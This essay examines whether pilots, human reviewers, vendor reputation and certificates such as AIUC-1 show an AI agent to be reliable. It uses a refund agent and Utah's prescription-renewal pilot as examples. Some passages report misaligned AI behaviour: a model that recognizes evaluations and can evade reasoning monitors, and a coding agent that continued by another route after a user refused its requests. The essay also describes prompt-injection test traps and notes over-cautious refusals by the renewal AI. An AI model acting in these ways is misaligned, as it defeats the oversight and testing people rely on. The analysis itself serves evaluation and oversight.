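In Utah, physicians judged renewals on the information that the AI had gathered. If it failed to ask about a new symptom, the reviewer might not know about the omission. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy examined the related question of whether the pilot should require access to patients' records. Some harms also come much later. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned that patients who get refills without a proper reassessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians made a similar objection,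 arguing that agreement rates alone don't establish that the AI is safe for independent use. That seems right to me, since an error that both the AI and the physician miss counts as agreement.

The model also has to stay the same. The AI refused renewal in 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of those refusals overly cautious. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, said that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That is sensible, but the tuned system would approve some requests that the old one refused, and the old approvals provide no evidence about those. About 9% of all requests were refused too cautiously, while about 19% were refused with physicians' endorsement, so careless tuning could do more harm than good. The contract also describes feeding clinical outcomes back into the AI's training. Each such change may improve the system, but it also makes the earlier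 trials less relevant.

### Agents that can tell they are being tested

The last assumption is that the agent will behave the same way after the pilot as it did during it. Testers of ordinary software rarely have to worry about this, but it is a practical concern with recent models.

References to a possible evaluation appeared much more often in the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra than in that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the AI news outlet Transformer. Apollo Research, an evaluator with early access to GPT-6 Astra, discounted its own test results for that reason. Such reasoning may be even more common than the written text shows, because GPT-6 Astra writes out less of its reasoning than its predecessors did.

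OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could evade monitors that read its reasoning, though the evidence came largely from tests in which researchers told it to. In OpenAI's alignment evaluations, Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. That is reassuring, but a model that recognizes evaluations more often could score better on them without behaving any better elsewhere.

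A pilot on real work has an advantage here over a laboratory test because the messages come from real customers. The retailer can preserve that advantage by giving the agent the same instructions, tools and data it will have later, and by not mentioning the pilot in those instructions. Shadow mode is riskier in this respect if the agent can see that its payments never go through.

### Passing tests and then failing customers

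Plumb reports that in VentureBeat's August survey, 61% of respondents whose organizations run evaluations before deployment had seen an AI agent or feature pass internal testing and then cause a failure in front of customers within the previous 12 months.

The figure is much less informative about how often a successful test misleads, because the survey report doesn't give the number of deployments. If every organization had deployed one agent or feature, the failure rate per deployment would be 61%. If each had deployed ten, with the same independent chance of failure, the rate would be 9%, and with 100 it would be about 1%. A company that tests carefully but launches something every week could therefore easily be in the 61% when a careless company with a single product isn't.

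The figure also combines agents with simpler AI features, so a chatbot that gave the wrong opening hours counts the same as an agent that deleted an account. There is no comparison with ordinary software, which can also pass tests and then fail.

Part of the explanation may be what teams test. Huo and colleagues cite evidence that only 7–8% of tests in open-source agent projects cover areas like security, performance and recovery from faults. They also note that there is no widely accepted standard for how much testing an agent needs, so "passed internal testing" can describe very different amounts of testing.

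### Making a pilot more informative

A retailer can learn more from the same number of refunds by choosing some of them deliberately. If 5% of claims are suspicious, a random pilot of 1,000 refunds will include about 50 of them. Even if the agent handles all 50 correctly, the upper limit on its failure rate for suspicious claims is still 5.8%. Adding 250 more suspicious claims from the archive would lower that limit to 1% if the agent handles those correctly too. To estimate the overall failure rate, the retailer then has to weight suspicious and ordinary claims by their normal shares, or the extra suspicious claims will make the agent look worse than it is.

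A tester can also plant traps to find weaknesses, such as hiding an instruction to ignore the returns policy in a customer's message or altering the date on a receipt. One failure is enough to reveal a weakness but doesn't show how often fraudsters will find it, so the retailer should fix the weakness and leave the result out of the failure rate. An outside team that attacked Doctronic's system this way found potential vulnerabilities, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, but the office judged that the pilot's safeguards substantially limited the risk to typical users. Traps should look like ordinary cases because the agent might be able to recognize a test.

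Before the pilot, the retailer should decide when to end it and what result will count as a pass. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of refunds are wrong, it could require no errors in 149 refunds, at most one in 236, or at most two in 313. Any of these is fine if the retailer chooses it in advance. If it starts with 149 and moves to the next size whenever there are too many errors to pass, an agent that gets exactly 2% of refunds wrong will pass about 9% of the time, not 5%. A separate rule should cover severe failures, so that a single leak of customer data ends the pilot even if the overall error rate is low.

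Doctronic's contract lists what the company must measure but sets no pass marks. Utah set them for a second pilot, in which Legion's AI renews psychiatric medications. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires the AI to reach more than 98% agreement with physicians on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. This is a clear improvement, but the first mark is less strict than it sounds. It allows four disagreements, which is compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to 3.6%. An AI with a true agreement rate of 97% would still pass about one time in eight.

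The marks could be too strict in another sense. If physicians reviewing Legion's cases agreed with each other only 91% of the time, hardly any system could reach 98% agreement with them, however good it was. Physicians may agree more often on Legion's narrower range of drugs, but the state would need to measure their agreement to find out.

Finally, the retailer should repeat the pilot whenever the model changes. Rerunning the old cases is an easy first step that can reveal new errors. But although the same agent may pass a case on one run and fail it on the next, ten runs of 100 old refunds are not equivalent to 1,000 new ones. The retailer also needs a fresh sample and enough time for errors to appear. If the vendor updates the model every month and disputes take 60 days to appear, the retailer will never have complete results for the model it is using. The retailer could ask the vendor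 to keep each version available for longer.

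## What human checkpoints catch

A clerk who reviews an AI agent's refunds stops some bad ones before the money leaves. The clerk's approval rate also becomes evidence when a manager wants to remove the checkpoint. But a checkpoint can be useful for stopping errors and still produce a record that provides almost no information about the agent. Respondents to VentureBeat's August survey picked human review as the reliability investment most likely to grow, so it matters how much reviewers catch.

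### Errors that get past the reviewer

If the agent gets a share e of its proposals wrong, and the reviewer catches a share c of those errors, the share of all proposals that go through wrong is:

e × (1 − c)

If an agent is wrong 5% of the time and a reviewer catches 60% of its errors, 2% of its outputs are errors that get through (5% × 40%). If volume then rises and the reviewer catches only 20% of errors, that share rises to 4%, even though the agent's error rate is still 5%.

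If volume rises from 60 refunds a day to 600 and the share of bad ones rises from 2% to 4%, the number of bad refunds goes from about one a day to 24. At three minutes each, 60 refunds take the clerk three hours, but 600 would take 30. A single clerk working an eight-hour day would have 48 seconds for each, so the catch rate would very likely fall.

The formula also treats all errors alike. Of 100 wrong refunds, 90 might be overpayments of $10 and ten might be fraudulent claims of $500 with perfect paperwork. If the clerk catches 60 of the overpayments and none of the fraudulent claims, the catch rate is 60%, but the clerk has prevented only $600 of $5,900 in losses.

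### What an approval rate can show

If the clerk never rejects a good refund, the rejection rate is e × c. A manager who sees only the rejection rate can't work out either number. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts (its later figure was 97%). If a retailer's clerks approved refunds at the same 93% rate, any of these combinations would fit:

| Agent's error rate | Reviewer's catch rate | Proposals approved | Proposals that go through wrong |
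| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7% | 100% | 93% | 0% |
| 10% | 70% | 93% | 3% |
| 14% | 50% | 93% | 7% |
| 35% | 20% | 93% | 28% |

For Claude Code, the figure is less worrying than it might look in the table, since many prompts probably concern harmless commands that a careful user would approve anyway. Approval rates are hard to interpret because they rise both when the agent is good and when the reviewer is inattentive.

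*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, argues that a record of only accept or reject decisions is no evidence that the reviewer told good output from bad. Without some measure of the reviewer's judgment, nobody can distinguish a carefully reviewed result from a rubber-stamped one. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which proposes a way to document what a bank's agent may do and how well it has been tested, concludes that even an independent assessor would need approval logs from the deployment to separate real approvals from reflexive ones.

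A trend in the correction rate can mislead as badly as a single rate. Under Weber and Taneja's promotion rule, an agent whose correction rate falls from 6% to 1.5% may qualify for more autonomy. But the correction rate would fall just as much if the agent stayed wrong 8% of the time and the clerk's catch rate dropped from 75% to 19%. Bad refunds that go through would meanwhile rise from 2% to 6.5% of the total, so the retailer would be promoting the agent while the clerk was catching far fewer of its errors.

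### How practitioners decide what to approve

The October 2026 study by Salerno and colleagues gives the most detailed account of how people handle an agent's requests. The researchers interviewed 18 people from June to August. Half of them worked in Sweden, and 13 worked at companies with more than 500 people. Of the 115 survey respondents, 107 answered the questions about permissions.

In the survey, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. Many look at only part of a request: 32% check which file it names, and 25% focus on the command or title. But 77% pay closer attention to requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected.

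A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the requests were all similar and "stopped caring". Another complained of having to click something every ten seconds, which defeats the purpose of a fast agent. Reading more of the agent's output is not an easy remedy, because 42% sometimes skip or cut short their review of its reasoning when they are short of time, tired or faced with too much information.

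In the survey, 70% said they oversee the agent more closely when the work is important or risky. Deadlines have the opposite effect. One interviewee who had three hours to deliver something described testing the result and shipping it without reading anything. The study doesn't show which effect is stronger when work is both risky and urgent, such as an emergency repair to a live payment system.

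About 32% step back from reviewing after the agent has performed reliably. This is partly sensible, and supporters of gradual autonomy recommend it. But the official process may still list these people as reviewers, and a manager may still count their approvals.

All of this is self-reported by volunteers, whom the researchers found largely through professional contacts and online communities. People tend to overstate their diligence, so I'd treat the 48% who said they read carefully as closer to an upper limit. The study also didn't test whether the careful readers caught more errors.

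### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation instead of looking for other evidence. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) summarizes the main findings on this and related problems, which researchers studied long before AI agents. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while taking away the practice they need to step in when the machine fails. Later research found that people monitor reliable automation less closely, and that trust and workload affect how much they rely on it.

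Reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors as an agent improves. Someone who sees one error in a thousand cases gets much less practice at finding them than someone who sees one in 20. Suppose an upgrade cuts the error rate of a retailer's refund agent from 5% to 2.5%, but the clerk who checks its work relaxes and catches only 20% of errors instead of 60%. The share of refunds that go through wrong would stay at 2%.

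### Experiments with planted errors

Dissanayake and colleagues tested how often people catch an agent's mistakes. They gave 36 people six short Python programming tasks each and a coding agent to write the code. The code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, with a comment pointing to the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect that the checks missed. The instructions warned participants that passing the checks did not guarantee that the code was correct.

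Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a usable result. For 34 of the 43 they didn't fix, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more checking than the required minimum, but often their checks couldn't have exposed the defect. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Across all the tasks, participants produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases, and in five of those they didn't realize what it meant.

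Programming skill seemed to help. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of their silent defects, and the six beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

The refund clerk's job is closer to an experiment that Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran with people who don't work in software. Besides testing written policies, Yan tested ordinary approval by asking one group of 34 people to allow or deny each of 18 actions during an agent's simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond anything the user had asked for, and participants blocked 59.6% of these. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

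The approval rate varied a lot by action. Only 21% of the group approved a public post announcing that the user was traveling, and 35% approved permanently deleting an old timesheet. But 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Many people would be happy for an assistant to make that call, so approving it isn't clearly a mistake. Excluding that call, the group blocked 68% of the overreach.

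Asking participants to review fewer actions did not clearly help. In a second group, an AI model approved eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. Participants in this group blocked 54% of the overreaching actions. But the session lasted only about 11 minutes, so fatigue had little time to build up in either group. Participants reported feeling in control under every design, including the one that blocked the least overreach.

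A better display may not fix the problem either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. People missed small but important errors in the standard list of the agent's steps. A new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. A retailer that judged such an interface by whether its clerks liked it would probably buy it, even though it might not make their checks more accurate.

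None of these catch rates should go straight into the retailer's formula. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks. Participants had nothing real to lose, so a clerk whose employer will lose $50 might do better. But the experiments also contained far more errors than most real work does (39% of the actions in Yan's overreached), so a clerk who sees one bad refund in a hundred may well be less alert. Still, the results make it hard to defend the assumption that a reviewer catches nearly everything, and even the review rates in the READY study depend on assuming that reviewers are right 90% of the time.

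### When a checkpoint works

Defenders of checkpoints can fairly argue that many of these failures come from asking people to review too much, too quickly, with too little information. Participants in the coding experiment readily noticed defects that caused visible failures. A reviewer with few cases, visible errors, enough time and real authority is much better placed to catch problems than someone clicking through prompts.

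*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends that deployers limit the number of cases assigned to each reviewer. When the queue exceeds that limit, the deployer should slow the agent down, pause less important work or add reviewers. A clerk who needs three minutes per refund can review at most 160 in an eight-hour day, and a sensible limit is lower.

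Reviewers' ability to catch errors depends on what they can see. Ding and colleagues describe a study by Wang and Wang in which people gave a coding agent feedback based only on its visible output. The agent never fully succeeded at a task, because people couldn't trace a bad result to its cause. Letting them see the code solved much of the problem. A clerk who sees only "Refund $42?" also lacks the information needed to judge the agent's work. The retailer should show the order, the customer's photo, the relevant part of the returns policy and the customer's earlier refunds on the same screen.

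A reviewer has authority only if a rejection stops the action. Reid and colleagues also want reviewers to be able to pause the work, revoke the agent's tools and reverse actions that are still pending. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that without that power, an approval may record only that someone clicked before an action they could not change. Salerno and colleagues interviewed someone who had refused several requests from a coding agent. The agent then stopped asking and continued by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether that route respected the refusals.

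People can also supervise an agent by interrupting it. Anthropic's experienced users approved fewer individual actions but interrupted more often. This approach suits work that people can undo. For a payment that they can't undo, even a mediocre checkpoint can be worth having, since catching 60% of errors cuts a 5% error rate to 2%. However, the approvals aren't good evidence for removing the checkpoint.

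### Testing the reviewer

The retailer can measure the catch rate directly by mixing deliberately wrong refund proposals in with the real ones and counting how many the clerk rejects. The payment system must block any planted refunds that the clerk approves. Airports test their staff similarly, by projecting images of fictional weapons onto X-ray scans of real bags.

If the clerk rejects 30 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The retailer can use this rate to estimate how many errors the agent made in its real proposals, which the approval rate alone cannot show. Suppose the clerk approved 97% of 1,000 real proposals over the same period and rejected the other 30, all of them rightly. If real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones, those 30 are about 60% of the total, so the agent made about 50 errors and 20 went through.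 Allowing for the margin on the catch rate, the agent made between 40 and 65 errors.

The estimate is weakest in assuming that real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones. If the planted errors were twice as easy to catch, the clerk would be catching only 30% of the real ones, which means the agent would have made 100 errors and 70 would have gone through. Participants in the coding experiment fixed 75% of the defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest, so the choice of planted errors matters a lot. Old disputes are a good source of realistic errors, but they include only mistakes that somebody noticed. The retailer should add some that a fraud specialist has designed to look ordinary.

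Reid and colleagues suggest another test, which is slower but uses real errors instead of invented ones. The deployer has someone judge past cases with plenty of time and information, then compares those judgments with what reviewers caught under their normal workload.

If a retailer with 60 refunds a day planted one error for every 20 real refunds, it would run three tests a day. Fifty tests would take about 17 days and cost $50 in clerks' time. The tests may also keep the clerk alert. In the coding experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. That second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence that the effect of an occasional surprise fades quickly. The effect of feedback may last longer. After participants saw how their first three solutions had done, the share of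 silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain some of the improvement.

The retailer also has to count wrong rejections. A clerk who rejected every proposal would catch every planted error but make the agent useless, and a clerk who expects punishment for each miss will be tempted to reject nearly everything. In Yan's experiment, people who were asked to approve or reject each action allowed 94% of the actions that the task required, so their catch rate didn't come from refusing everything.

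### The EU rule on human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, which include systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The vendor must design such a system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

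- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse its output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

A separate article requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An agent that rejects job applications would count as high-risk, but an ordinary refund agent probably would not.

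Article 14 of the Act was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this to no later than December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit, and August 2, 2028, for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules. Deployers should therefore check the consolidated text of the Act before relying on any of these dates.

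Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action, although for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, it normally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It also sets no minimum catch rate, so a company could train its reviewers about automation bias, give them a stop button and still have a checkpoint that catches only one error in five. Regulators and courts would have to settle whether that counts as effective oversight.

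Rules like this may not work as intended. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a 2022 study by Green, who compared 41 government oversight policies with research on how people use computers. Green concluded that people generally could not perform the functions the policies assigned them. Article 14 at least names automation bias as a problem, but people who know about a bias can still be subject to it. Measured catch rates would give a deployer much better evidence of effective oversight than a long list of approvals.

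## What a vendor's reputation and certificates tell a buyer

A retailer still choosing a refund agent has no clerks' records to examine. It can watch a demonstration, but the vendor picks the cases, and the retailer usually can't inspect the code or the model. So it considers who is selling the agent. A well-known vendor has more to lose than an unknown one if its product is bad, which is a reason to expect more care. The strength of that reason depends mostly on whether customers would find out that the product was bad.

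### When reputation works

The economist George Akerlof explained the underlying problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using used cars as his main example. Sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't, so buyers will pay only what an average car is worth. Some owners of good cars then decide not to sell. This lowers the average value of the cars still for sale, so buyers offer less and more owners of good cars decide not to sell.

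Suppose a good refund agent is worth $100,000 a year to a retailer and costs its vendor $70,000 to supply, while a poor one is worth $20,000 and costs $10,000. If half of the agents on the market are good and buyers can't tell which, buyers will pay at most the average value, $60,000. Vendors of good agents can't cover their costs at that price, so they leave, and only poor agents remain. Good agents stay on the market only if buyers believe that at least 62.5% of the agents on sale are good.

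When buyers can't judge quality, bad products can drive out good ones. Akerlof pointed out that guarantees, brand names and licences can all prevent this. A brand name lets disappointed customers punish the seller by refusing to buy its other products. Suppose a large vendor could save $200,000 a year by skipping tests of its refund agent, but would lose $5 million in business if customers found out. Skipping the tests would lose money on average if the chance of discovery were above 4%. For a start-up with the same saving but $500,000 of business to lose, the chance would have to be above 40%.

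An established vendor's reputation is a reason to buy from it only when the buyer is worried about failures that customers would notice. A leak of customer data would probably become public, so the vendor has a strong reason to prevent one. An agent that pays 3% too much in refunds might never embarrass the vendor, since overpaid customers keep quiet and the retailer may not audit, so reputation is weaker evidence about overpayments than about leaks.

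A buyer's threat to leave also weakens after the purchase. Once a retailer has connected an agent to its order, payment and returns systems, switching may cost more than putting up with the errors. A vendor may also have earned its reputation with a different kind of product. Twenty years of reliable accounting software shows that a company can build programs that do the same thing every time, but that skill is only loosely related to building an agent that interprets customers' explanations.

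### What vendors disclose about their agents

Buyers could rely less on a vendor's reputation if vendors published their test results. Most don't, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which covers 30 widely used, general-purpose agents as they stood at the end of 2025. The researchers looked for 45 pieces of public information about each agent, then gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Companies responded in some form for 23% of the agents but gave substantive comments on only four.

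Eight of the 45 fields concerned safety, such as the results of internal tests, outside testing and known incidents. Across the 30 agents, the researchers found no public information for 135 of these 240 safety fields. Only four agents (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) had their own system card, a developer's report on a system's risks and test results. A case study in the same paper counts only two, so the category is somewhat loose. Other vendors mostly relied on documents about the underlying model, which can't show what happens once someone gives that model a payment tool and a returns policy.

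Reputation predicts disclosure to some extent. Staufer and colleagues found the most thorough reporting at large AI companies, and Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. Agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had information in one field each. But the agents a retailer would most likely buy, the enterprise platforms for automating business tasks, had the largest gaps, with 66% of their safety fields empty, compared with 44% for chat agents. Many of these platforms come from famous software companies, including Microsoft, Salesforce and IBM, so a buyer can't assume that a famous vendor has published safety evidence.

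HubSpot, whose Breeze product lets businesses build their own agents, reports a penetration test by an outside firm but gives no methodology or results. It also lists compliance with SOC 2 and with privacy laws. These documents mostly concern how HubSpot protects data. The customer is responsible for many of the safeguards, because the business that sets up an agent decides which actions need approval, and agents that start automatically can run without any approval.

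The Index shows the same pattern. All but five of the 30 agents had some documented compliance standard, but 25 disclosed no internal safety results, and only three had documented third-party testing. Vendors may test more than they publish, and a large customer can often see confidential reports after signing a nondisclosure agreement. A small retailer has less leverage and may get only the certificate. The Index leaves out agents built for a single field, so it doesn't show whether specialist refund agents are better documented.

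### Different brands, same model

Nearly all of the agents in the Index ran on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. The main exceptions came from Chinese developers with their own models. Two vendors with separate reputations may therefore sell products that fail on the same cases.

This matters most to a retailer that buys a second brand of agent to check the first. Suppose each agent is wrong on 5% of refunds. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 0.25% of refunds. But if half of each agent's errors come from a weakness in a model they share, both are wrong on about 2.6%, ten times as many.

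A clean record at other companies is also less informative than it looks when vendors share a model. If ten vendors all restrict the same model to the same easy work, their lack of public failures is weaker evidence than ten independent tests would be. Staufer and colleagues note that sharing does let evaluators concentrate on a handful of models. They also stress that much of an agent's behavior comes from its tools, memory and planning, so the finished product still needs testing.

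A buyer can at least ask which model an agent uses. Nine agents in the Index, all enterprise products, let customers choose among model providers, so a retailer could run its checking agent on a different model family from the agent it checks. The two agents' errors still wouldn't be fully independent, because both might misread the same badly written returns policy.

### What SOC 2 and ISO 42001 cover

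A certificate that a vendor shows a retailer most likely concerns the vendor's organization, not the agent. In SOC 2, the standard example, independent accountants assess a company's controls over its information systems, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). They issue a report with an opinion, though salespeople often call it a certificate. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the institute opened a consultation in October on changes to those criteria. ISO 42001 is an international standard for how an organization manages AI, including who is responsible for risks and how it reviews them.

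AIUC-1 is a newer scheme that concerns the agent itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025. Applied to the refund agent, the three differ like this:

| Scheme | What the auditor examines | What it could show a retailer | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SOC 2 | The vendor's controls over its systems and data | The vendor removes former employees' access to customer records | Whether the agent can be talked into a refund |
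| ISO 42001 | The vendor's procedures for managing AI | Somebody at the vendor reviews the agent's risks and follows up | Whether the agent's safeguards work |
| AIUC-1 | Controls on a particular agent, plus attacks on the agent | The agent resisted certain attempts to make it misuse its tools | How often it misjudges this retailer's ordinary refunds |

The first two are still worth having, because a vendor that lets former employees keep their passwords endangers its customers however good its agent is. But they aren't evidence that the agent itself decides refunds correctly.

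Sensiba, an audit firm, similarly describes ISO 42001 as a good standard for managing AI that does not measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work. Sensiba sells audits under both schemes, so it gains if a vendor decides it needs both certificates, but it describes the difference between them accurately.

### How AIUC-1 tests an agent

AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and effects on society. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) gives one of the fuller accounts of the testing, though Mindgard sells security tests that would help a company pass. Auditors review evidence that the vendor has put the controls in place. Testers then run the agent through more than 5,000 scenarios based on real failures. Many of the scenarios are attacks, such as hiding an instruction in a document that the agent will read. People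 also try to break the agent by hand, using sequences of steps that scripted tests wouldn't include.

A certificate lasts 12 months, with technical tests every quarter. AIUC also updates the standard every quarter. The January 2026 revision changed dozens of requirements and added many controls for voice agents, so an agent that passed in December may have met different requirements from one that passed in February.

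Quarterly testing is much better than an annual audit for a product that changes often, but if a vendor updates its model every month, customers will still use some versions that nobody has tested under the scheme. Mindgard found no published procedure for repairs or grace periods when an agent fails a quarterly test, and advises companies to ask their auditor.

The voice-AI company ElevenLabs, the first to earn the certificate, reports that its agents went through 5,835 tests across 14 risk categories, an average of about 417 per category. If those were independent, typical cases and the agents had passed them all, the upper limit on their failure rate in each category would be around 0.7%. But many of the tests are variations on one kind of attack, and attacks are deliberately unusual, so that limit doesn't apply to ordinary refunds. A buyer would learn more from a list of the tests the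 agents failed than from the total number they took.

AIUC accredited Schellman as its first auditor. Sensiba has provisional accreditation and names Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as other auditors in the scheme. The British standards body BSI also offers the certification (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*).

The certificate is spreading quickly among companies that sell to businesses. KPMG had one of its own AI systems certified and lists the coding tool Cursor, the legal AI company Harvey, and Fin, known for its customer-service agent, among the other holders. Fin's agent is probably the closest to the retailer's refund agent. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in November BlackLine described itself as the first certified platform that uses agents for financial operations.

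Citing these names is partly another appeal to reputation. A scheme that large companies adopt may well be good, but they may also adopt it because their customers have started asking for it. Mindgard considers the scheme realistic mainly for large businesses because of the cost of audits, continuous testing and repairs. A missing certificate is therefore weak evidence against a five-person start-up and somewhat stronger evidence against a vendor that could easily afford one.

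### The conflict of interest in AIUC-1

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 framework, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests and issues the certificates. It also sells insurance that depends on certification. The security researcher Zack Korman argues that these roles create a conflict of interest at every step. Lenny Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, agrees that the incentives are the most important question about the scheme. He compares it to credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies whose debt they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

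In Akerlof's model, a lenient certificate can fail to keep good agents on the market, even if good agents are more likely than poor ones to earn it. Suppose half of all refund agents are good and 90% of the good ones earn a certificate. If strict auditors pass only 20% of the poor agents, about 82% of certified agents are good, and a retailer with the values used earlier would pay about $85,000 for one. If lenient auditors pass 60% of the poor agents, only 60% of certified agents are good. The retailer would then pay at most $68,000, and vendors of good agents still couldn't cover their costs of $70,000.

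AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them the opposite incentive, because losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC. Co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk". This is a good answer in principle, because an insurer that certified a dangerous agent would have to pay for the damage, whereas a rating agency could collect its fee and face only embarrassment when a bond failed.

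The strength of AIUC's incentive to be careful depends on who pays the claims. According to Mindgard, AIUC is not a licensed insurer. It designs and prices policies for a licensed carrier, which pays the claims, and it earns a commission that may depend partly on how large the losses are. Suppose a vendor pays a premium of $100,000, AIUC keeps $15,000, and the agent then causes an insured loss of $1 million. The carrier pays the $1 million. AIUC might lose some of its commission and, if this happened often, the carrier's business. That gives AIUC a reason to be careful, but a much weaker one than if it had to pay the claim itself.

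The reply also doesn't apply to every certified agent. Insurance is a separate purchase, so a vendor can hold the certificate without a policy. AIUC would then earn money from the certification without sharing in the losses. Even with a policy, the incentive covers only losses that lead to claims. A retailer that overpays $40 a few times a day might never make a claim, and a customer whom the agent wrongly refuses is even less likely to. An insurer that has reason to care about the $1 million leak therefore has very little reason to care about these smaller errors.

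AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues against letting developers of advanced AI choose their own safety auditors. It proposes requiring them to carry liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own money on the safety assessment. This is close to the founders' argument, but the proposal works best if the company that assesses the risk also pays the claims.

In October, AIUC partnered with the AICPA, a much older organization. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the two have launched a joint offering, which they describe as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The partnership addresses part of Zeltser's criticism, that AIUC-1 rested only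 on AIUC's own authority, but it doesn't by itself separate the author of the tests from the seller of the insurance.

### Auditors who work for the company they audit

The vendor also chooses and pays its auditor under both SOC 2 and AIUC-1, so an auditor who finds too many problems may not be hired again. Schellman says that it works only as an assessor and never as a consultant. That removes the conflict of selling consulting to the companies it audits, but Schellman still has an incentive to keep them as audit clients.

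According to Zeltser, AIUC runs the technical tests for AIUC-1 itself, while the auditor gathers evidence and writes the report. One advantage is that a vendor can't look for a more lenient tester. Mindgard, however, says the accredited auditor is responsible for the testing. A buyer should therefore ask who attacked the agent during testing and who paid them.

The Journal of Accountancy reports that some accountants also warn that the push to produce many SOC 2 reports quickly may reduce quality and objectivity. The AICPA has issued guidance to help reviewers who check other firms' work find problems in SOC 2 audits.

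In March 2026, an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up that automates preparation for SOC 2 and other compliance reviews, of supplying customers with fabricated evidence and relying on auditors who approved reports with little checking. Delve denied this, saying that it provides software and templates and that independent, licensed auditors issue the final reports. An anonymous post isn't enough to establish the allegations, but under both accounts the buyer depends on the auditor. If Delve is right, a report's trustworthiness rests on the auditor's independence, which a retailer that receives a finished PDF has almost no way to check.

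Good experimental evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran in Gujarat, India. The state required certain industrial plants to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported them to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

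The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One continued as before. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference did not come merely from hiring more honest people. Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count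 on a favorable report.

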